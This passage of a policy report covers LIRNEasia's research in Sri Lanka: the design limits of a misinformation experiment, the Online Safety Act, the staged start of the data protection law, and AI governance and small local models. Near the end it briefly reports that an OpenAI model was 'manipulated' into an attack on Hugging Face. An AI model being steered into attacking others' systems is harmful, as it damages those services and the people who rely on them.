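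The briefing is a more serious problem for the comparison. Staff told the treated groups, but not the control group, about information disorder and said the material would help them tell false information from accurate information. Treated people may therefore have tried harder on the next test, or become warier of every card. In interviews with 31 participants three to four months later, people from the treated groups described themselves as more cautious and less trusting of social media. Caution is useful against scams, but on this test it could push people towards the middle answers, which earn more points. A fairer control group would have heard the same briefing and then read the newspaper.

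A smaller concern is that the training group's sessions took place on separate days from the other groups', so differences in who attended or in the conditions on the day could have affected its results.

LIRNEasia filled quotas for characteristics such as age, education and social class instead of drawing a random sample. Random assignment still allows a fair comparison within the sample, but the gains may be larger or smaller in the country as a whole. People also took part under supervision at a test centre. A fact-checking site may help someone who spends 20 minutes on it there, but judging by the survey, few people would visit one unprompted. To act on Galpaya's advice about money, a funder would also need to know what each measure costs per person and how many people would choose to use it.

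LIRNEasia used the findings at a workshop in November 2025, where journalists, teachers, campaigners and others designed responses to misinformation. According to LIRNEasia's *From Evidence to Action* (2025), they proposed an AI tool for detecting misinformation, training for village officers and religious leaders to spot harmful rumours early, courses adapted to particular platforms, and local "ambassadors" who would report rumours to national media. The plans that rely on local people fit the survey finding that people check news with those they know. But the experiment tested none of these plans, and trusted village officers can also spread rumours.

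### What the Online Safety Act does

Under Sri Lanka's previous government, Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in January 2024 by 108 votes to 62, as NDTV's *Sri Lankan Parliament Approves Controversial Online Safety Bill* reported. The government said it needed the law to deal with online fraud, abuse and false statements that affect national security, according to Reuters' *Sri Lanka parliament passes bill to regulate online content* (2024). Opponents said it would suppress free speech.

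The Act provides for a five-member Online Safety Commission, which is not part of the courts but can decide whether a statement is false and harmful. Section 12 makes it a crime to threaten national security, public health or public order by communicating a false statement. It also covers false statements that promote "feelings of ill-will and hostility" between classes of people. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, a fine of 500,000 rupees, or both.

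LIRNEasia's published case against the Act is the work of Rohan Samarajiva and Sachini Ranasinghe, a lawyer and researcher at the institute, not of Galpaya. Samarajiva drafted the institute's response when the Ministry of Justice asked for comments in August 2025. His main points were that the Act's drafters had not understood how posts go viral, that several offences were vague, and that the law should follow existing laws where possible (LIRNEasia, 2025).

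In *What to do about Online Safety Act?*, Samarajiva and Ranasinghe (2025) called for Parliament to delete section 12 and abolish the commission. They argued that trained judges might be able to interpret words like "ill-will", but that five people outside the judiciary should not decide what is true. In the survey, many people who knowingly shared a false story did so to debunk it, so anyone enforcing a law on false statements has to work out why a person posted.

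They also argue that the Act had failed by its own standard. Its supporters had promoted it as protection for women whose partners harass them with intimate images. By October 2025, people had brought six cases under it. None of the complainants was a woman, and all but one were in politics. A court had dismissed one case on preliminary grounds, and the other five were ongoing. The first case had also drawn more attention to the story its complainant wanted to suppress.

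Six cases are enough to show that the courts were not providing quick relief. They are much weaker evidence about the commission, because the government had never set it up. Women may also have avoided the courts because the process is slow and public, which is a reason to offer them another route.

Samarajiva and Ranasinghe proposed that a small unit in the national cybersecurity agency or the telecom regulator screen complaints and pass them to the platforms through a fast channel. People could appeal against arbitrary removals. They expected orders from a commission to slow the process, because companies would send each one to their lawyers. Their plan would probably be faster when a platform wants to help, but it offers little when a platform refuses. A government could still press the unit to flag its critics' posts, so protection for those critics would depend largely on the appeals.

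### Other objections and the Act's status

Many others opposed the law. Ada Derana reported concerns from Sri Lanka's Human Rights Commission, the Bar Association, the International Commission of Jurists and the Asia Internet Coalition, an industry group whose members include Apple and Amazon. The Centre for Policy Alternatives, a Colombo think tank, called for repeal and objected to how secretly the bill was drafted and how quickly it passed, according to Colombo Telegraph's *Take Immediate Steps To Repeal Online Safety Act*.

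The procedure can be defended on the grounds that the Supreme Court had reviewed the bill and the ministry had added the changes the court required. But according to the Parliament of Sri Lanka, members received those changes only on the morning the two-day debate began, which left them little time to judge whether the amended text was any clearer.

The government that took office later in 2024 had promised in its manifesto to amend the Act and remove its restrictions on free expression. Ravi Karunanayake, an opposition member, sought to repeal it and presented the Parliament of Sri Lanka's *Online Safety (Repeal) Bill* (2025) in May 2025. He said the Act had helped only a handful of people while many others remained slandered (Perera, 2025, *Opposition sponsored legislation to repeal Online Safety Act*). Party leaders scheduled a debate on his bill for 23 June 2026 (Daily Mirror, *Online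 Safety Bill to be repealed this month*).

Later that week President Anura Kumara Dissanayake told Parliament that the government would not enforce the Act in its current form and was preparing a revised version, according to Citizen News' *President Announces Plans to Revise Online Safety Act*. He said the new bill would protect freedom of expression. A promise not to enforce a law protects people less than repeal does, since a later government could still enforce it.

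In June 2026, Ranasinghe made a similar argument about groundwork when she examined an opposition bill to restrict social media for children under 16. According to LIRNEasia's *Online Safety*, she accepted that children might need more protection but questioned whether the bill was the right solution and whether anyone had done the preparation needed to make it work.

### Hate speech and AI fakes in Sinhala and Tamil

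Prompt removal depends on people or software recognizing harmful posts in local languages. UN Sri Lanka reported that in May 2025 people posted hate speech and threats of violence against those attending memorials for Sri Lanka's war dead, and that the presence of clergy at one event set off anti-Christian disinformation. A moderator who doesn't know what the memorials mean could easily miss such a threat.

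LIRNEasia has worked on the technical side of this problem since at least 2021, when it published *A corpus and machine learning models for fake news classification in Sinhala*. The corpus is a set of Sinhala texts for training software to classify news, and others may reuse it freely, even commercially. *Use of AI in classifying misinformation white paper* followed in 2022.

Data were still scarce in July 2025, when Merl Chandana moderated a panel on using AI against misinformation. According to LIRNEasia's *Can AI assist in solving the very problems it creates?* (2025), Uthayasanker Thayasivam, a computer scientist at the University of Moratuwa, said there was too little Tamil text to train and test accurate tools. Organisations also lacked the trust and infrastructure to share the data they had. General-purpose models have improved a great deal since then, but without good Tamil test data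 it is hard to tell how many errors they make. In November 2026 LIRNEasia held a closed roundtable on AI, media and misinformation, and then a panel on developing language models for local languages.

AI-generated fakes had not displaced older methods by the time of the 2025 panel. Aldu Cornelissen, co-founder of the South African firm Murmur Intelligence, said that phone calls, leaflets and rumour networks did more damage than AI in his country's 2024 election. That election is more than two years old, and the panel expected AI campaigns to grow as the tools spread. His example still shows a limit of AI detection, because programs that scan social media can't detect misinformation spread by leaflet.

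Even a good detector would not change what platforms earn money from. LIRNEasia describes a cycle in which a larger audience attracts more advertising, which pays for better algorithms to hold people's attention. Few advertisers check whether the content beside their ads is accurate, so a false story can earn as much as a true one. Smaller news outlets may run more sensational stories to compete. Regulation could make this worse. The institute notes that only the largest platforms can comply with new fact-checking rules, so the rules could protect them from smaller rivals.

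## Comparing laws and policies: data protection, AI readiness and global rules

The Online Safety Act is one of many laws that affect who can see and use information in Sri Lanka. Governments usually write such laws at different times and for different purposes, so the laws often conflict. LIRNEasia studied these conflicts in India, Indonesia, Nepal, Pakistan, the Philippines, Sri Lanka and Thailand, and studied only data protection in South Korea. Its regional overview, *Harnessing Data for Democratic Development in South and Southeast Asia* (2025), examines tensions among policies on privacy, competition, open data, cybersecurity and AI. IDRC, the institute's main funder, paid for the work.

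### How seven countries' data laws fit together

For the Sri Lankan study, *Data Governance Framework*, Natesan and Rajapakse (2025) read the country's laws and policies and interviewed selected officials. They sorted the rules into those that increase the public's access to data, such as the right to information, and those that reduce it, such as privacy, security and copyright laws. Reducing access isn't necessarily bad, since privacy depends on it. They also asked how each law came to be written, whether its drafters admitted the trade-offs, and what happened when agencies lacked the staff or money to carry it out. They did most of the research in late 2023 and early 2024, so some of the legal detail is out of date.

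Pranesh Prakash, who co-led the regional project, summarised its comparison of seven countries at a LIRNEasia event. All except Pakistan and Nepal had a government open data portal. Rules that force companies to keep data inside the country did the most harm in India, Thailand and the Philippines. Prakash (2025) says in *Harnessing data for democratic development in South and Southeast Asia* that none of the seven had struck a good balance between protecting personal data and leaving room for research, free speech and innovation. That last finding is an expert judgement, and a privacy campaigner could read the same laws and conclude that they are too weak.

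Prakash also argued that European Union law is often a poor model for developing countries, because their governments and companies have less capacity to apply it. LIRNEasia had made much the same argument about telecom price controls. But Natesan and Rajapakse report that supporters of Sri Lanka's privacy law expected the European model to help trade.

Privacy and openness often conflict. Jompon Pitaksantayothin, the project's Thai researcher, argued in a February 2026 article (summarised in LIRNEasia's *Data privacy Archives*) that a newer privacy law has left Thai officials confused about what they may disclose under older transparency laws. Sri Lanka may soon have the same problem.

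### What the Personal Data Protection Act requires

Sri Lanka's Personal Data Protection Act became law in March 2022. It covers "controllers", the organisations that decide why and how to use personal data, and "processors", which handle data on their behalf. It also applies to foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in Sri Lanka or monitor their behaviour there.

Under Sri Lanka's *Personal Data Protection Act, No. 9 of 2022*, a controller needs a specific purpose and a lawful basis, such as consent, for using personal data. It may hold only the data that purpose requires, must keep them accurate and secure, and must delete or anonymise them when it no longer needs them. It must assess the possible harm before profiling people extensively or monitoring a telecom network. The Act gives people the right to see and correct their data and, in some cases, to have them erased.

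The Act also gives people a limited right to have automated decisions reviewed. If a ministry's program removes a family from the list for cash payments, the family can ask the ministry for a review only if the decision was based "solely" on automated processing and is likely to have an "irreversible and continuous impact" on the family's rights. If an official approved the program's list, the ministry could argue that the decision was not fully automated. A family that went hungry for four months and then got its payments back might not meet the second condition. The right also doesn't apply if another law authorises the automated decision, or if the person consented to it. European law has a lower threshold, because it covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

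In October 2025 Sri Lanka's Parliament passed the *Personal Data Protection (Amendment) Act, No. 22 of 2025*. It extended the review of automated decisions to decisions that affect constitutional rights, including equality and non-discrimination. Other changes loosened the law. Controllers no longer have to send every impact assessment to the regulator, only those it asks for. Government bodies, which generally had to keep personal data in Sri Lanka under the original Act, may now use foreign cloud services unless the minister restricts a category of data.

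### What is in force

The amendment also removed the deadline for bringing the Act into force. Under the 2022 text, most of it had to be in force within three years. The minister can now bring each part into force on any date, or not at all. The Gazette of Sri Lanka's *Order under subsection (3) of Section 1* (2026) set a date for some of the main provisions and left out others.

| Provisions | What they cover | Status in late 2026 |
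|---|---|---|
| Part V | The Data Protection Authority, which is the regulator | In force since July 2023 |
| Sections 2 and 3 | Who the Act covers, and its priority over other laws | Start on 1 January 2027 |
| Part I | Duties when using personal data | Start on 1 January 2027 |
| Part III | Data protection officers, impact assessments, breaches and transfers abroad | Start on 1 January 2027 |
| Part II | People's rights, including review of automated decisions | Not in the July 2026 order |
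| Part VII | Penalties and exemptions | Not in the July 2026 order |

From January a bank will have a legal duty to keep accurate records about its customers, but the customers will have no right under the Act to see or correct them. The regulator won't be able to fine the bank either. Even after penalties start, a company will face one only if it disobeys a directive from the regulator, and the penalty will be at most 10 million rupees at first. Neelakandan's *Data Protection in Transition* (2026), a law firm's guide, points out that people may still have some protection under other laws.

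There are reasons to start with the duties. Organisations need to know what data they hold before they can answer requests about it, and the regulator is new. It had a board from August 2023, but Fernando (2026) reported the appointment of a director general only in March 2026. The Data Protection Authority's *Personal Data Protection Circular* (2026) tells public bodies that the authority will investigate complaints and hear appeals only once the relevant provisions are in force. Still, by January organisations will have had nearly five years to prepare, and the government has given no date for the remaining provisions.

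The regulator's independence is also in doubt. An early draft of the law called for a body "controlled by the government", and Natesan and Rajapakse commend the drafters for removing those words. But the president appoints the board and its chair, and the regulator's rules need the minister's approval. In July 2026 Anura Kumara Dissanayake was both president and the responsible minister. One person could therefore appoint the regulator's board, approve or block its rules and decide when it could start imposing fines, even though ministries are among the largest holders of personal data.

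### When a salary is both public and private

The Right to Information Act of 2016 lets citizens ask public bodies for records. Officials can refuse to release personal information if it has no connection with public activity or if releasing it would invade someone's privacy without good reason, but a larger public interest can still justify disclosure. The Court of Appeal upheld the release of salaries at Litro Gas, a public body under the Act, after a citizen asked for them.

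The privacy law defines personal data far more broadly than the information law does, as anything that can identify a person, including financial data. An official who doesn't want to publish salaries could cite it. Each law also contains a clause giving it priority over other laws, so the texts alone don't settle which one takes precedence. They also conflict on storage. The information law requires public bodies to keep records for at least 10 or 12 years, while the privacy law bars them from keeping personal data longer than necessary.

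The privacy law allows exemptions to protect the right to information, but Natesan and Rajapakse doubt that this resolves the conflict. The problem will be worse from 1 January, when the clause that gives the privacy law priority takes effect, because the government has not set a start date for Part VII, which contains the exemption clause.

LIRNEasia sent written comments on the privacy bill while Parliament's drafters were consulting the public, and later evaluated the comments' effect, according to LIRNEasia's *Data Governance Archives*. Natesan and Rajapakse praise that consultation but note that the government never published its results. They also criticise the Act for having no exemption for journalism.

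The Nation's *Data governance* reported that Galpaya told an event in Thailand there is "never a perfect way" to reconcile the right to information with privacy, and that countries succeed as long as they keep making incremental improvements. That is a reasonable standard for countries with few lawyers and small budgets, but the order of the changes matters. A government that brings the secrecy rules into force before the exemptions could make public records harder to get for years, even if the overall plan is sensible.

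### Who should control data

In February 2025 Galpaya spoke at RightsCon, a digital rights conference in Taipei, about the first global report of the Observatory on Information and Democracy, whose steering committee she sits on. She discussed the business models that let a few companies accumulate data, which the report covered. She also said the report had overlooked governments, which collect large amounts of data on citizens as they digitise services. Agencies often keep those data in silos, where neither innovators nor civil society can use them, according to LIRNEasia (2025).

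One remedy in the report was to give communities control over data. Galpaya warned against "fetishizing community approaches". She said that many communities lack the money and skills to run their own data systems, and that some exclude people. She accepted that community control suits certain issues and kinds of data, but argued that broader problems need compatible national and cross-border systems with strong regulation.

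The best argument for community control is that privacy law protects individuals, while some harms fall on groups. A phone-record map that shows only totals for each mast identifies nobody, so Sri Lanka's privacy law, which covers only personal data, doesn't apply to it. But a lender could use the map to avoid a poor neighbourhood. No resident could stop this by refusing consent, but a body representing the whole neighbourhood might bargain over who gets the map and for what purpose. A community may also know things about its data that a distant ministry doesn't, such as which families share a phone.

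Galpaya's point about exclusion is a strong reply. Someone has to speak for the neighbourhood, and that person may be a landlord or a local politician. Sri Lanka's welfare lists show the risk, since she and her colleagues found that local politics had distorted them. Her point about resources is weaker. If a fishing village can't afford to manage its catch data, a government or donor could pay for it, as donors pay for LIRNEasia.

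National systems can also exclude people. Sri Lanka's welfare payments, for example, missed many of the poorest households. Galpaya's alternative also depends on strong regulation, which Sri Lanka doesn't yet have for personal data. Until it does, moving village records into a national database could leave people less protected. A mixed arrangement seems more promising, with national law setting minimum rights and communities having a say over data that describe them as a group.

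In a second talk at the conference, on jobs, Galpaya suggested another kind of control. She said platform workers should be able to take their data with them when they switch platforms, and that "digital lockers" could let them share credentials by consent. A driver with five years of good ratings would then not have to start from nothing on a rival app. This would weaken the hold of large companies without needing a community to run it, although it does little about harms to groups. She also called for fair competition and tax rules between local and international platforms, and for regulators to look beyond short-term benefits to consumers, because a well-funded global company can come to dominate a local market.

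### Scoring countries on responsible AI

The Global Index on Responsible AI compares governments' commitments to responsible AI, and their capacity to act on them, in more than 140 countries. For the 2024 edition, local researchers checked each of 19 themes for government actions, government frameworks such as laws and strategies, and work by others such as universities and campaign groups. Merl Chandana led the index's regional team at LIRNEasia and wrote its Asia report with a colleague, Sukitha Bandaranayake, according to LIRNEasia's *AI Governance Archives*.

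A written policy is weak evidence of what officials do, so it makes sense to look at their actions separately. Sri Lanka's right to information law, for example, ranked fourth in the world in the Centre for Law and Democracy's rating of the quality of such laws. The law requires ministries to publish certain information without being asked, but a study by Verité Research, a Colombo think tank, found that over 70 percent of them had put less than 40 percent of the required information online. The ministry of technology scored lowest.

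Compliance with a law can improve without any change to its text. Natesan and Rajapakse report that the share of public bodies with a "moderately satisfactory" record rose from 6 percent in 2017 to 35 percent in 2024. An index based only on laws would not have shown the poor compliance or the improvement.

Sri Lanka's privacy law would be even easier to score misleadingly. In 2023, an index that checked only for a data protection law and a regulator would have credited the country with both, though no company yet had any duties under the law. A better index would record dates, budgets and decisions. For AI, it could count how many government systems have had an impact assessment and how many people have successfully challenged an automated decision. Small countries might have little to report, but even a count of zero would be useful information.

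Chandana similarly argued at RightsCon that regulation alone can't ensure responsible AI and that countries also need training and public education. He advised governments to start with small, well-planned AI projects, which reveal gaps in the rules before much money is at stake.

### Small models instead of chips

Galpaya applied similar reasoning to national AI strategy in New Delhi in June 2026, while discussing a report on India's digital economy by ICRIER, the Indian research council. India is investing in chips and computing power as well as applications. *LIRNEasia CEO Helani Galpaya at the Launch of State of India’s Digital* (Sudusinghe, 2026) reports her view that this may not be realistic for Asian countries with fewer resources. She suggested that many of them might gain most from applications and from small models designed for local needs.

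She also proposed that governments or others provide "public goods" to help local AI developers cut costs and win consumers' trust. Her examples included open language resources, low-cost testing of models and a public data repository. Economists call something a public good, such as street lighting, if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be kept from using it. Companies tend to underprovide such goods because they can't charge for them, which is the usual argument for public funding.

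Open language resources come closest to being public goods. Many developers can copy a collection of Sinhala texts without using it up. But its owner could put it behind a paywall, so it is a public good only if the owner publishes it under an open licence.

Sri Lankan law makes that harder. Copyright lasts for 70 years after an author's death, and Ashwini Natesan, speaking at the same event as Prakash, said the country would need a new exception if developers are to train AI on copyrighted works. The privacy law doesn't exempt personal data that are already public, such as social media posts. In principle, anyone who collects such data must notify each person concerned. The law makes an exception where this would take disproportionate effort, but the exception refers to archiving, and Natesan and Rajapakse say only that it might cover web scraping. A developer building a Tamil collection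 from public posts would be taking a legal risk.

Model testing is mostly not a public good, although its published results are, since anyone can read that a chatbot misunderstands a third of medical questions in Tamil. A laboratory can turn away customers who don't pay, and the staff and computing time it spends on one company's model can't be used for another's. Test questions can also lose their value through use, because a developer who trains a model on them will get a high score that means little, so a testing service needs to keep some of them secret. Subsidies may still be justified, since consumers can't easily judge a model for themselves, but larger companies could pay fees.

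Some data in the repository, such as rainfall records or bus timetables, can be open to all, but household electricity records need controls on who sees them. Even without names, they could reveal how a particular family lives. Galpaya's list of shared services is sensible, but each item needs its own funding and access rules.

### The risk of relying on foreign models

A supporter of India's strategy could object that a country without its own chips or large models depends on foreign companies. A supplier might raise its prices, drop support for a small language or withdraw its service over a political dispute. If hospitals and tax offices relied on that service, the damage could be serious. Small local models may not solve the problem, because developers often make them by adapting a larger model that someone else trained.

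Buying chips wouldn't make a small country independent either, as it would still rely on foreign manufacturers for replacements. A cheaper protection is to use models that anyone can download. A government that keeps a copy on its own computers can keep using it whatever the developer does later, though it may miss improvements. Neighbouring countries could also share the cost of a computing centre.

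Galpaya's "small models" proposals would help here because a ministry with a good Sinhala test can compare suppliers and switch when one becomes too expensive or unreliable. Her plan is weakest for services that need the most capable models, if only a few foreign companies offer those models. Governments should identify these services before depending on them.

### Global rules and the most advanced AI

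Galpaya has taken LIRNEasia's work to several international meetings. In October 2025 she attended a UN Development Programme conference in Oslo on new ways of governing, where her session drew on the institute's comparison of Asian data policies and its research on responsible AI. The audience at the Maldives symposium in August 2026 consisted of public auditors and others from 26 countries. Auditors are useful to reach because they can often demand records that outside researchers can't get. For example, an audit office could check whether a welfare agency had assessed its software for harm. International indexes usually lack this kind of evidence.

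LIRNEasia also launched the Asia AI4D Observatory in February 2026 with the East-West Management Institute and the JustJobs Network. IDRC and Britain's foreign ministry are supporting the three-year project. LIRNEasia says it will produce evidence, connect people working on AI across the region and inform AI laws in South and Southeast Asia. It defines responsible AI as safe, rights-based, sustainable, inclusive and suited to its context. A country with few specialists may have to choose among those aims, as it does with data laws.

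Chandana has been more visible than Galpaya on the risks of the most advanced AI. In December 2025 he told *The Morning*, a Sri Lankan newspaper, that the country's health, transport and finance sectors were already using AI, so its risks were not a distant concern. In an August 2026 television interview, he discussed the "wonders and dangers" of AI, including the attack on Hugging Face. LIRNEasia wrote in its summary that the OpenAI model had been "manipulated" into the attack.

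LIRNEasia's accounts of Galpaya's talks in Taipei and New Delhi mention no position on whether humans could lose control of advanced AI or how governments should respond to that risk.
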